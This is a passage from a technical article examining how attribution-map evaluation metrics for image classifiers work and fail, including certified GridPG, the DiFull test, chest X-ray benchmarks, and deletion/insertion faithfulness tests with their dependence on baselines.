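$$L_i = \frac{S_i}{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_{n^2}}$$

The score is 1 if all the positive attribution lies in the correct cell, and $1/n^2$ if it is spread evenly over the grid. Chance is therefore 0.25 for a 2 × 2 grid and 0.11 for a 3 × 3 grid, so results from different grid sizes are not directly comparable. In the small-image experiments of *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), methods generally scored lower on the larger grid.

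The main advantage over a hand-drawn box is that the background in the target's cell also counts as correct. If the classifier recognizes the car partly by the road, a map that marks the road is not penalized, because the road is in the same cell. Marking the centre also no longer helps, since a disc in the centre of a 2 × 2 grid covers all four cells equally and scores exactly 0.25.

GridPG assumes that the classifier can recognize each photograph when shown alone. Otherwise the correct cell may contain no evidence for the class, and the score becomes random. Böhle and colleagues therefore choose the photographs with the highest class scores, and Rao and colleagues accept only those that the network classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99. This selection leaves out the doubtful cases, for which a pathologist probably most wants an explanation.

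The assumption that the other cells contain no evidence for the class is more questionable. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly when it is shown alone, but in the grid, features of the second dog raise the score for the first dog's breed. A map that marks both dogs loses points although it describes the network correctly. Rao and colleagues found that many of the worst-scoring maps highlighted features the network might well have used, and they could not tell which of these maps were wrong.

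A grid of four photographs also differs from the single photographs in the training data. Relying on a good grid score for ordinary images means assuming that the method behaves similarly on both.

### The certified version

Anani and colleagues adapt GridPG to their certified maps by counting pixels instead of adding up scores. Let $C_j$ be the number of certified-important pixels in cell $j$. Certified GridPG is then

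$$cL_i = \frac{C_i}{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_{n^2}}$$

The evaluation uses 100 grids of 2 × 2 photographs. Each grid measures 448 × 448 pixels, so each photograph covers 50,176 of the 200,704 pixels.

Because a cell holds only a quarter of the grid, the choice of $K$ limits the score. Suppose a map ranks every pixel in the correct cell above every pixel elsewhere, and all of its top-$K$% pixels are certified. No map could localize better, yet at $K = 50\%$ half of those pixels must lie outside the correct cell.

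| $K$ | Pixels in the top $K$% | Highest possible score if all of them are certified |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100,352 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 60,211 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 50,176 | 1 |
| 10% | 20,070 | 1 |

Anani and colleagues found that LRP, RISE and Occlusion localize almost perfectly at $K = 10\%$. They suggest that certifying fewer pixels sharpens the focus on the correct photograph. This may be partly true, but the perfect map just described would also rise from 0.50 to 1 as $K$ fell from 50% to 10%, with no change in how it ranks the pixels. One can compare results at different values of $K$ by calculating how far each score lies between chance and the maximum. A score of 0.45 is 80% of the way from chance to the maximum at $K = 50\%$, but only 27% of the way at $K = 10\%$.

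The score also doesn't depend on how many pixels were certified. An almost entirely blank map with 40 certified-important pixels, 38 of them in the correct cell, scores 0.95, while a map with 20,000 such pixels, 15,000 of them in the correct cell, scores only 0.75.

In the 2025 study, the plain gradient had the highest Certified GridPG of all the backpropagation methods at the input layer of ResNet-18 with $R = 0.10$, but its %certified was close to zero. On two larger networks, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients had the highest localization scores, although almost none of their pixels were certified.

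Anani and colleagues compared robustness and localization across all five networks at $K = 30\%$. At this setting, a fully certified map cannot score above 0.83, but a map that abstains almost everywhere can score 1. Some of the apparent conflict between robustness and localization may therefore come from the formula. One remedy would be to divide the number of certified-important pixels in the correct cell by the largest number possible at that $K$. At $K = 10\%$ that number is 20,070, so the map with 38 correct pixels would score 0.002 and the map with 15,000 would score 0.75.

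The value of Certified GridPG can vary under changes within the certified radius, although Anani and colleagues say it stays the same. A pixel cannot switch from important to unimportant within that radius, but it can lose its certificate. For a map with only 40 certified-important pixels, a few losses could noticeably change the score.

### When the model uses a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a sound reason for it. Suppose the hospital that treats the most severe cases puts a marker in the corner of its X-rays, and a network learns to detect pneumonia from that marker. A faithful map will highlight the corner. If radiologists have outlined the diseased part of the lung, this map scores zero, while a map that highlights the diseased part gets a perfect score even though the network did not use the lung.

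A method could easily score well on localization without examining the classifier. It could run a separate object detector on the image and colour in whatever object matches the predicted class. This method would succeed at the Pointing Game on almost every image and score close to 1 on GridPG, but its maps would be the same for a sound classifier as for one that relies on shortcuts.

With a grid, the faithful map no longer loses points, because the marker is in the same cell as the lung. But for the same reason, GridPG can't distinguish this map from the one that highlights the lung.

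Real benchmarks contain cases like this too. Zhang and colleagues show a photograph of a bathroom for which the sink's map highlights the faucet, because the two usually appear together. They count this as a failure and write that the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet". But if the network learned to recognize sinks by their faucets, the map is right. Sagemüller and Verdier point out that maps that miss the object may be the most informative, since they can show that the classifier relies on an unexpected part of the image.

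Sagemüller and Verdier still expect a useful method to score about as well as the best existing ones. On their sample of PASCAL photographs, Grad-CAM scored 90.5%, against 70.9% for the centre. They take the high scores of existing methods as a sign that classifiers largely base their decisions on the objects themselves. This argument is reasonable for an average over many ordinary photographs, because Grad-CAM contains no object detector and is unlikely to find the objects by luck. The argument is much weaker for a single image, or for a network trained on X-rays from a few hospitals.

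They also mention that several researchers seem to have used the Pointing Game to choose their methods' settings. If so, those researchers selected the settings whose maps best match human annotation, so a high score afterwards is not independent evidence that the classifier used the object.

### Disconnecting the cells

Rao and colleagues designed a test, called DiFull, that can show for certain that some attributions are wrong. An ordinary convolutional network computes evidence for each class at every position in the grid and then averages it over all positions, so every cell can influence every output. In DiFull, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own classification stage, which averages only over that cell. The output for the top-left cell therefore depends only on the top-left photograph. If a map for this output marks anything in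 another cell, it is wrong, whatever the other photograph contains.

The top-left and bottom-right cells also each contain a photograph of the same class. A map that highlights everything typical of the class will mark both, although only one can have influenced the output.

Grad-CAM at the final layer made this mistake. It gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so if the top-left dog leads to a high weight for a feature map that responds to fur, the bottom-right dog's fur is highlighted too. In an ordinary network both dogs would contribute to the output, so marking both could be correct. But the test shows that Grad-CAM can't distinguish a feature that affected the output from the same feature in a place where it had no effect. This matters to a pathologist if a slide contains several similar clusters of cells.

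The gradient methods localized almost perfectly on DiFull because changing a disconnected photograph cannot change the output, so the gradient there is zero. But at the input layer on the ordinary GridPG, the same methods placed almost as much positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside it. Their success on DiFull therefore shows that they do not credit photographs that cannot affect the output, but it does not show that their maps are informative.

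RISE did poorly in both tests. Rao and colleagues explain that a pixel in the wrong cell gets credit whenever it is visible in the same random mask as pixels in the correct cell. In the 2025 study, however, RISE was among the best methods for localization. The change in formula probably explains part of the difference. If RISE averages class probabilities, every pixel gets a positive score. Suppose the pixels in the correct cell get 0.12 and all the others get 0.10. GridPG is then $0.12 / (0.12 + 3 \times 0.10) \approx 0.29$, which is barely above chance. Certified GridPG depends only on the ranking, so at $K = 10\%$ the same map could score 1.

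Neither test checks where inside the correct cell the attribution lies. Rao and colleagues blurred Integrated Gradients maps widely enough to mix attributions more than a hundred pixels apart. On one of their two networks, VGG11, the blurred maps at the input layer scored higher on GridPG than Grad-CAM did at the final layer. They suggest that the blur lets positive and negative attributions cancel out, leaving the positive ones concentrated around the object. This may well make the maps easier to read. But each cell was 224 pixels wide, so the higher score cannot show whether the fine detail the blur removed was noise or a correct record of the pixels the network used.

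Failing on the disconnected network shows that a method is faulty, but a method that passes may still make errors that this arrangement cannot expose.

### Chest X-rays

Medical benchmarks use regions drawn by people, because doctors want to know whether a map shows where the disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. The comparison with radiologists makes the result easier to interpret, because experts do not all draw the same outline and no map could be expected to match one of them perfectly.

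All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest where the diseased area was small or had a complex shape. This is unsurprising because Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid, but doctors could also most easily overlook these findings. Grad-CAM localized better when the network was more confident, so a doctor who turns to the map because the network is unsure will tend to get a worse one. In *Solving the 'black box'*, a report for radiologists, Ridley quotes the team's conclusion that such maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

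The benchmark cannot show whether the maps or the network were at fault. Grad-CAM may have misrepresented a network that relied on the diseased area, or correctly represented a network that relied on something else. The link with confidence fits both explanations, because a network that is unsure may not have found the disease. A hospital that wants to use the maps to point doctors to the disease can reject the whole system without knowing which explanation is right, but a researcher who wants to rank attribution methods needs to know.

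The more recent *MedicalPatchNet* is a classifier that works on the X-ray in patches and produces its own map, so it needs no separate attribution method. Its developers trained it on 223,414 X-rays from 64,540 patients, using only labels for the whole image, such as "pneumonia" or "fracture". They compared its maps with outlines from the CheXlocalize dataset, mainly using the hit rate, which works like the Pointing Game, and the mean intersection over union. They used the same two measures to score Grad-CAM and two related methods, applied to a standard network, EfficientNet-B0.

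This comparison changes both the network and the source of the map. If the patch-based maps match the outlines better, they may describe their network more accurately, or a network restricted to patches may rely more on the diseased area. Intersection over union can also give an accurate map a low score. For example, an enlarged heart is one of the conditions in the training data, and a network might detect it from the edge of the heart alone. A map that marked only this edge would be accurate, but it would overlap very little with an outline of the whole heart.

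## What deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness measure

Faithfulness tests measure how the network responds when the pixels a map ranks highest are removed. They don't need a radiologist's outline of the lung, which is little help in judging the map if the network may have relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image. If the network detected pneumonia from the marker, its confidence should fall sharply when the marker is removed, but removing the lung should have little effect.

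Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two most popular tests of this kind along with RISE. The deletion test starts from the complete image and removes pixels step by step, from the highest score to the lowest. After each step, the network's probability for the class it originally predicted gives one point on a curve. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score is the area under the curve. For an image $x$ with $d$ pixels and a network that gives the class a probability $f$, the two scores are

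$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x \text{ without its top } i \text{ pixels}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x \text{ with only its top } i \text{ pixels})$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. If the probability drops from 1 to 0 once 5% of the pixels are removed, the deletion score is about 0.05. If it stays at 1 until half of them are removed, the score is about 0.5. If the probability rises from 0 to 1 once the first 5% of the pixels are inserted, the insertion score is about 0.95.

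The deletion test measures whether the network needs the pixels that a map ranks highest, and the insertion test measures whether those pixels are enough. Suppose a tissue slide contains two tumours, either of which would lead the network to output "tumour", and the map marks only one. Deleting the marked tumour leaves the other, so the network's confidence stays high and the map's deletion score is poor. Restoring the marked tumour alone is enough for the correct output, so the insertion score is good. In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) describe an image for which a map and its exact complement both lead to a correct prediction, and object that the deletion test assumes a single correct explanation.

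Both tests use only the order of the pixels, not the size of their scores. Infidelity, a more formal measure, does use the sizes. Neither deletion nor insertion penalizes a map for marking too much. Singh and colleagues compared two masks for the same image, one covering about a quarter of it and the other 89%. The masks' insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986, and their deletion scores were identical.

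*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion favours sharp maps because they quickly destroy the main evidence, while insertion favours broad maps because they also restore secondary evidence. When its method used finer grids, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which tested 100 ImageNet photographs, RISE had a better insertion score than LRP (0.50 against 0.28) but a worse deletion score (0.044 against 0.014). *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also reports that insertion tends to favour broad maps, and avoids ranking methods by insertion alone.

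A further difficulty is that probabilities barely change while a network is very confident. In a two-class network, a raw score of 10 in favour of "tumour" corresponds to a probability of 0.99995, and a raw score of 5 still corresponds to 0.993, so removing half of the evidence would hardly show on the curve. When Biswas (2026) tested Grad-CAM maps for a deepfake detector in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, a deletion analysis ranked the maps in the opposite order to every other measure. He attributes this to probabilities close to 1 on the fakes that the detector recognized best. He then divided each image into 64 patches, removed one at a time, and correlated the rank of each patch's Grad-CAM score with the rank of its effect. Ranks don't depend on how compressed the probabilities are. But removing single patches makes the problem of the two tumours worse, because removing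 only one tumour has little effect.

### Deleting only certified pixels

Anani and colleagues adapt the deletion test to their certified maps. They start with the map at the lowest $K$, replace every pixel certified as important (with zero, for example) and record the network's confidence in the original class. They repeat this at each higher $K$. A pixel that reliably stays in the top 5% also stays in the top 10%, so each step removes the earlier pixels and some new ones. They treat a steep drop in confidence after removing a small fraction of certified pixels as a sign of high faithfulness.

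The number of pixels removed at each step depends on how many the method certified. For example, one method might certify 80% of its top-$K$% pixels and another 10%.

| $K$ | Pixels in the top $K$% | Removed if 80% are certified | Removed if 10% are certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,509 | 2,007 | 251 |
| 10% | 5,018 | 4,014 | 502 |
| 50% | 25,088 | 20,070 | 2,509 |

Anani and colleagues plot confidence against the deletion step and describe no correction for the number of pixels removed at each step. At the first step, the more robust method would therefore remove eight times as much of the image, so confidence would probably fall further even if both methods ranked the pixels equally well. A method with almost no certified pixels would remove almost nothing, so confidence could not fall however accurate the ranking was.

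This affects the study's main comparison. At the input layer, LRP and RISE caused the steepest first drop, but they also had the highest %certified. Their maps may well be the most faithful, but the curves can't show how much of the drop comes from the ranking and how much from the number of pixels removed.

%certified already measures how little a map with few certified pixels tells the user, so lowering the map's faithfulness score for the same reason counts this twice. Plotting confidence against the number of removed pixels would separate faithfulness from %certified. For the first step in the table, one could remove, for each method, the 251 pixels that stayed in the top 5% in the largest number of noisy copies.

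The faithfulness score has no guarantee of its own either, because the certificate doesn't cover the network's output. Anani and colleagues list the score among their three certified metrics, but they state only for the other two that the value stays the same within the certified radius.

### A model with two features

The value that replaces a removed pixel is the baseline, like the starting image in Integrated Gradients. A model simple enough to calculate by hand shows how strongly the result can depend on it. Take

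$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$$

at the input $(4, 1)$, where the output is 7. With a baseline of zero, removing feature 1 lowers the output by 4 and removing feature 2 lowers it by 3, so feature 1 matters more. With a baseline of $(2, -1)$, removing feature 1 replaces 4 by 2 and lowers the output by only 2. Removing feature 2 replaces 1 by −1 and lowers the output by 6, so now feature 2 matters more. The deletion curves are as follows.

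| Baseline | Feature 1 removed first | Feature 2 removed first |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 7 → 3 → 0 | 7 → 4 → 0 |
| $(2, -1)$ | 7 → 5 → −1 | 7 → 1 → −1 |

A map that ranks feature 1 first gets the better deletion score with the first baseline and the worse score with the second. Even though this model is fully known, which map is more faithful depends on the choice of baseline. In any linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing the value $x_i$ by $b_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. Integrated Gradients computes exactly this, so it gives the best possible ranking when it uses the same baseline as the test.

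The choice of baseline also matters for medical images. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the network might classify a black patch over the lung as a collapsed lung. A pixel value of zero is black in an image file, but many ImageNet classifiers first subtract the dataset's average colour, after which zero is a greyish tone. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as defining what is being compared, and want every study to report it with the map.

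A method also has an advantage if it computes its maps with the same alteration that the test uses. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes this point about Value Zeroing, a method for language models that sets features to zero and records the effect on the prediction. In theory, Value Zeroing should get the best possible score on a test that measures the same effect. This holds only if removing several features together has an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects, since the test removes many at once. RISE is in a similar position in the 2025 study because it hides pixels by dimming them to zero, the replacement value that Anani and colleagues give for their test.

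### Eleven baselines

No simple formula gives a baseline's effect in a deep network, so Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared many baselines by experiment in *Back to the Baseline*. In their first test, they computed maps for more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs with over 15 attribution methods and a ResNet50 network. In the main comparison, they scored 14,000 explanations with eleven baselines. Five of these replaced the removed pixels with a single colour: zero, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the image. Two filled the area with random noise, two shuffled pixels nearby or across the whole image, and two scrambled the image's frequency components. They also scored 6,000 explanations for a vision transformer with nine baselines.

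The ranking of the methods on the deletion test changed considerably with the baseline. Picard and colleagues show this in charts without quantifying it, but they warn that a researcher could choose a baseline that favours a particular method. An earlier study had recommended subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more stable measure, but this didn't solve the problem when Picard and colleagues tried it with ten baselines and twelve methods.

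On the ResNet50, the insertion ranking hardly depended on the baseline, though it was less stable on the transformer. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was, in the network's own features, from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the training data. With a good map, the network's confidence rises early, so much of the area under the curve builds up while most of the image is still missing. The deletion score came mainly from the first few steps, when the image was still largely intact. They don't find the stability of the insertion ranking reassuring, because they think the test favours whatever quickly makes a very strange image resemble the training data again, and this depends little on the baseline.

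They also argue that the instability isn't specific to deep networks. In a linear model with a zero baseline, the best deletion order ranks the features by $w_i x_i$, and Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all produce that order. For a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, they conclude that the plain gradient is optimal. The best order does then depend only on the weights, but they seem to have reversed it. The noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average and so raises the output by $0.5w_i$, which in the two-feature model is 0.5 for feature 1 and 1.5 for feature 2. Altering feature 1 first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, whereas the plain gradient puts feature 2 first. The proof also differs from the experiments, in which uniform noise replaces the pixel instead of being added to it, and the best order is by $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$. The general conclusion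 still holds, because the best order differs from one baseline to another.

A good baseline should remove the information in a pixel without producing an image unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual baselines did both. The more information a baseline removed, measured by the drop in class scores, the further the images moved from the training data. Some baselines weren't even empty to the network, since the ResNet50 often predicted a class with high confidence from an image of the baseline alone.

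Picard and colleagues argue that filling the gap with a generative model can distort the test, even though the result resembles a natural photograph. Their example is a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with new snow, so the classifier's confidence stays high even though the map correctly marked the snow as important. If the test removes the dog, the generative model may put snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky".

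One paper instead proposes a separate baseline for each network, an image optimized so that the network's last layer receives only zeros. In the paper's tests, this baseline removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data. Some of this success follows from the method itself, because the optimization forces the network's features towards zero, and both the class scores and the distance from the training images depend on those features. Scores are also harder to compare between networks because each network has its own baseline.

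### Unfamiliar images and retraining

When confidence falls during a deletion test, the deletion may have removed evidence the network used, or the holes in the image may themselves have lowered the confidence. If a map's top pixels are scattered across the photograph, the test measures the network's sensitivity to speckles. Anani and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with the grid-like patterns at the final layer of ResNet-18. Deleting those patterns sharply lowered the confidence, although the certified pixels were no more likely than chance to lie in the correct photograph.

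One can check for this by deleting pixels in the same pattern elsewhere in the image. If the confidence falls just as far, the holes themselves are the likely cause.

Picard and colleagues mention another difficulty that Hase and colleagues raised in 2021. Training doesn't determine how a network responds to images it has never encountered, so its response can depend on the random weights it started with. Two networks that agree on every ordinary slide might therefore disagree about a half-blackened one, and the same map could get different deletion scores on them for reasons unrelated to ordinary slides. Removal is somewhat easier to define for a vision transformer because the model processes an image as separate patches.

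In 2019, Hooker and colleagues suggested retraining the network so that it isn't tested on unfamiliar images. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images and trains a new network from scratch on what is left. Because the new network has trained on images with holes, a drop in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels contained useful information. Singh and colleagues note that ROAR takes a lot of computation, introduces new biases and evaluates a method on a whole dataset, so it can't assess the map for one patient. One possible bias comes from the shape of the holes, since the new network could learn to recognize a car from a car-shaped hole.

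A ROAR score also depends on whether other pixels contain the same information as the removed ones, whereas a pathologist wants to know which pixels her network used. For example, an attribution method might correctly highlight the hospital's marker on every X-ray for the network that uses it to detect pneumonia. ROAR removes all the markers and trains a new network, which learns to use the lungs and may be just as accurate. If it is, the method gets a poor score even though its maps described the original network perfectly.

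To limit the damage, later tests removed only some of the marked pixels, and some also fine-tuned the network briefly. Singh and colleagues object that even brief fine-tuning changes the network being tested.

### Maps trained on the test

The deletion and insertion tests were designed to judge maps produced by other procedures. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) introduces Ra-NEM, a method trained directly on the deletion and insertion curves. Ra-NEM leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network that turns the classifier's internal features into a map. During training, Ra-NEM picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others with zeros, blur or noise. The second network learns to rank the pixels so that the classifier's probability for its original answer stays as high as possible. Training took ten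 passes over 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

This procedure directly optimizes insertion. Møller and colleagues write that this is equivalent to optimizing deletion, but the formula behind their claim removes the *least* important pixels first, whereas the standard deletion test removes the most important ones first and examines what is left. In the slide with two tumours, ranking either tumour highly would be enough to meet the insertion objective, but a good deletion score requires the map to rank both highly.

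Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on four classifiers with 1,000 other photographs, measuring faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 and RISE 0.422. Ra-NEM scored best on three of the classifiers, but on the fourth, VGG16, it came fifth with 0.395, while RISE scored 0.532. Ra-NEM took about 0.004 seconds and RISE almost 13.

These maps have the best curves for three of the four networks, but a good curve doesn't establish faithfulness, because a strong optimizer can find any way of keeping the confidence high, including ways that have little to do with the intact photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues had already warned that an oval region on a plain background might be classified as a balloon. In one of the Ra-NEM examples, the map marks the shaft of a hammer and the outline of its head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the network can recognize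 the hammer without most of the head. They may be right, but even if the outline is enough for recognition, the network may not have relied on it when the whole hammer was visible.

One experiment counts against the suspicion that Ra-NEM merely learned to exploit particular baselines. It included versions trained for the ConvNeXt classifier with only one baseline each. The version trained with noise scored 0.465 on the standard test, which instead uses blur for insertion and zero for deletion. The version trained with all three baselines scored 0.468. The maps therefore worked almost as well when tested with baselines not used in training.

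Other supporting results are less independent. Changing the ResNet50's prediction required removing 17% of the image when Ra-NEM chose the pixels, compared with 24% when RISE chose them. This is another removal test with a zero baseline, so a method that does well on the insertion curves will probably do well here too. A better check would use a network whose basis for an answer is known, such as one trained to respond to a marker, and test whether the optimized map highlights that basis.

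Singh and colleagues also train a method on their own metric, which subtracts a penalty for large masks. The metric uses a threshold to separate relevant from irrelevant pixels, and they recommend choosing the one that gives the highest final score. A high score therefore partly reflects the search for a favourable threshold.

### What several baselines can show

Tomsett and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the results of removal tests depend on the type of alteration, the number of steps and the order of removal. Møller and colleagues cite that paper and respond by using more than one baseline. For the ConvNeXt classifier, they report the following differences between the insertion and deletion scores.

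| Baseline | RISE | Integrated Gradients | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.429 |
| Zero | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.466 |
| Blur | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.261 |
| Blur for insertion, zero for deletion | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.468 |

Møller and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that the scores change but the ranking appears stable. In the fourth row, which is the setting they use for their main results, Integrated Gradients overtakes RISE. A reader who saw only that row would get the order of these two methods wrong for each of the single baselines in the first three rows. Ra-NEM comes first in all four rows, so its lead over these two methods doesn't depend on choosing a particular baseline. But its lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with the zero baseline to 0.063 with blur, which an average over the rows would hide.

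The best argument for keeping the tests is that every point on a deletion curve comes from a real experiment on the network, in which someone replaced certain pixels with certain values and measured the change in confidence. The result becomes misleading when researchers treat it as the effect of "removing" the pixels in general, or average it with results for other baselines. In the two-feature model, the zero baseline and the baseline of $(2, -1)$ give opposite rankings, and both are correct. Reported separately, they show that the output depends on both features and that the features' relative importance changes with the baseline.

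Agreement between baselines is stronger evidence when the baselines have different faults. Black and grey patches both create sharp edges, so their results could agree only because of those edges. Blur avoids the edges but leaves coarse information in the image. Noise removes that information, though it adds a texture that may not have appeared in the network's training data.

A hospital could also choose a baseline that matches its clinical question. To test whether a network relied on a red cluster of cells, it could replace the cluster with healthy tissue from another slide, then do the same to an equally large area elsewhere as a control. If the network's confidence falls when the cluster is replaced but not when the control area is, and also falls when the cluster is blurred or filled with the average colour, the network probably relied on the cluster. If confidence falls only when the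 cluster is blacked out, the black patch itself may be the cause.

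## Where the three scores agree and where they part

The 2025 study is the main evidence on how the three scores relate, because Anani and colleagues computed all three for the same twelve methods. These are RISE, Occlusion, five backward methods (the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, LRP, and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient) and five activation methods (Grad-CAM, its forerunner CAM, and the later variants Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM).

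The five networks were ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The study omits LRP and CAM for ViT-B/16. The results come from 100 confidently classified photographs and 100 grids, with a certified radius of 0.10 unless stated otherwise.

Anani and colleagues report stability and localization for all five networks but the deletion test only for ResNet-18, so only ResNet-18 has all three scores. They present most results as charts, which the following table describes in words.

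| Layer | Method (ResNet-18) | Pixels certified | Localization | Drop in confidence at the first deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | RISE | Most of all methods | High, almost perfect at $K = 10\%$ | One of the two steepest |
| Input | LRP | Second most | High, almost perfect at $K = 10\%$ | One of the two steepest |
| Input | Occlusion | Few | Similar to RISE | Between LRP and Grad-CAM |
| Input | Plain gradient | Almost none | Best of the backward methods | Between LRP and Grad-CAM |
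| Input | Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient | Almost none | Next after the plain gradient | Between LRP and Grad-CAM |
| Input | Guided Backpropagation | Almost none | Worst of the backward methods | Between LRP and Grad-CAM |
| Input | Grad-CAM | Few | About chance or worse | Smallest |
| Final | RISE, Occlusion, LRP | Many | High | Large for most methods |
| Final | CAM, Grad-CAM | Many | Highest | Large for most methods |
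| Final | Grad-CAM++, Layer-CAM | Most of the activation methods | Good, but below chance at larger radii | Large for most methods |
| Final | Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Most of all methods | Chance | Large |

Anani and colleagues conclude that LRP and RISE strike the best balance. They give no formula for balance, so this is a judgement from the charts. Their conclusion is hard to dispute at the input layer, because few other methods had enough certified pixels for the localization and deletion scores to mean much. LRP localized slightly worse there than the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, but the maps from those three methods were nearly empty.

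Part of the conflict between stability and localization comes from the certification threshold. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ from 0.60 to 0.75, fewer pixels were certified, but localization improved for every method except the activation methods at the input layer, which failed at both settings. They suggest that a stricter threshold keeps only the most dependable pixels. A researcher can trade one score for the other by adjusting the threshold, without changing the attribution method.

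The good localization at the input layer also didn't extend to VGG-11. Anani and colleagues think this is because VGG-11 lacks skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, so gradients are degraded by the time they reach the input. That could explain the results for the backward methods, but RISE and Occlusion don't use gradients and also localized poorly on VGG-11. On the vision transformer, RISE again had the best balance, while the activation methods did worse than on the other networks.

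### The most stable maps in the study

The three scores disagree most clearly on the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation at the final layer of ResNet-18. These two methods have the most certified pixels and a steep drop in confidence, but their localization is at chance level. Anani and colleagues attribute the drop to the damage that deleting a grid-like pattern does to the image.

Their Appendix G complicates the explanation. It shows both methods certifying every pixel as *unimportant* on grids of four photographs at $K = 50\%$. Such a map leaves no pixels to delete, so confidence couldn't fall. The deletion test used single photographs, so both results may be correct, but only if the maps differed between the two experiments.

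The result in the appendix is also impossible under the study's definition. At $K = 50\%$, every noisy copy should label exactly half of the pixels unimportant, so the probability of that label, averaged over all pixels, is 0.5. A pixel needs a probability above 0.75 to be certified as unimportant, so at most $0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3$ of the pixels can qualify. For every pixel to be certified, the software must have labelled far fewer than half of the pixels important. This could happen if many pixels had the same score. For example, a program that labels only pixels above the median important would label none important in a map where every pixel has the same score.

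ResNet-18 should indeed produce a flat map here. After its final layer, the network only averages each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ positions and adds up the averages with fixed weights $w_k$. The class score and its gradient at position $p$ are therefore

$$y = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p A_p^k, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_p^k} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

The gradient is the same at every position and for every photograph. Guided Backpropagation gives the same result because this last stage has no units where it could discard negative signals. Anani and colleagues attribute the patterns to max-pooling, which fits VGG-11 better than ResNet-18 because VGG-11 has max-pooling after its last convolution. ResNet-18's only max-pooling layer is close to the input and cannot affect a gradient computed near the output.

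The patterns on single photographs may therefore come from rounding errors or from the way the software ranks tied pixels. Either could produce the same pattern every time, which would explain the perfect stability. The pattern would then contain no information about the photograph, which would support the view that the drop in confidence came from damage to the image.

The localization score for these maps is doubtful too. If a map has no certified-important pixels, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score depends on the value the software substitutes. Still, of the three tests, only the localization test exposed the problem. For most methods at the final layer, the first deletion changed the network's prediction, so the deletion test hardly distinguished the useless maps from the useful ones.

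The same formula explains why CAM and Grad-CAM had similar scores on this network. CAM weights each feature map by $w_k$, and Grad-CAM weights it by the average gradient, $w_k / Z$. Apart from this constant factor, the maps differ only because Grad-CAM drops the negative values, so their agreement is not independent evidence for either method.

### Better localization on brain scans

Localization can also improve without a clear improvement in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used Grad-CAM throughout and varied the network's training. Their data were 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with brain tumours (meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour). They trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with an extra penalty called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC),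 which encourages a scan's map to flip or crop in the same way as the scan. They used the radiologists' tumour outlines only to test the maps.

Akter and colleagues repeated the experiment five times with different groups of patients held back for testing. The averages were as follows.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing Game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
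| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF resembles the deletion test but removes whole regions of the image, in order of their average score. The two localization measures clearly improved. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Insertion and deletion each changed by 0.05, less than the standard deviation across the five test groups (0.06 or 0.07), so these changes may be due to chance. Akter and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no consistent gain in faithfulness.

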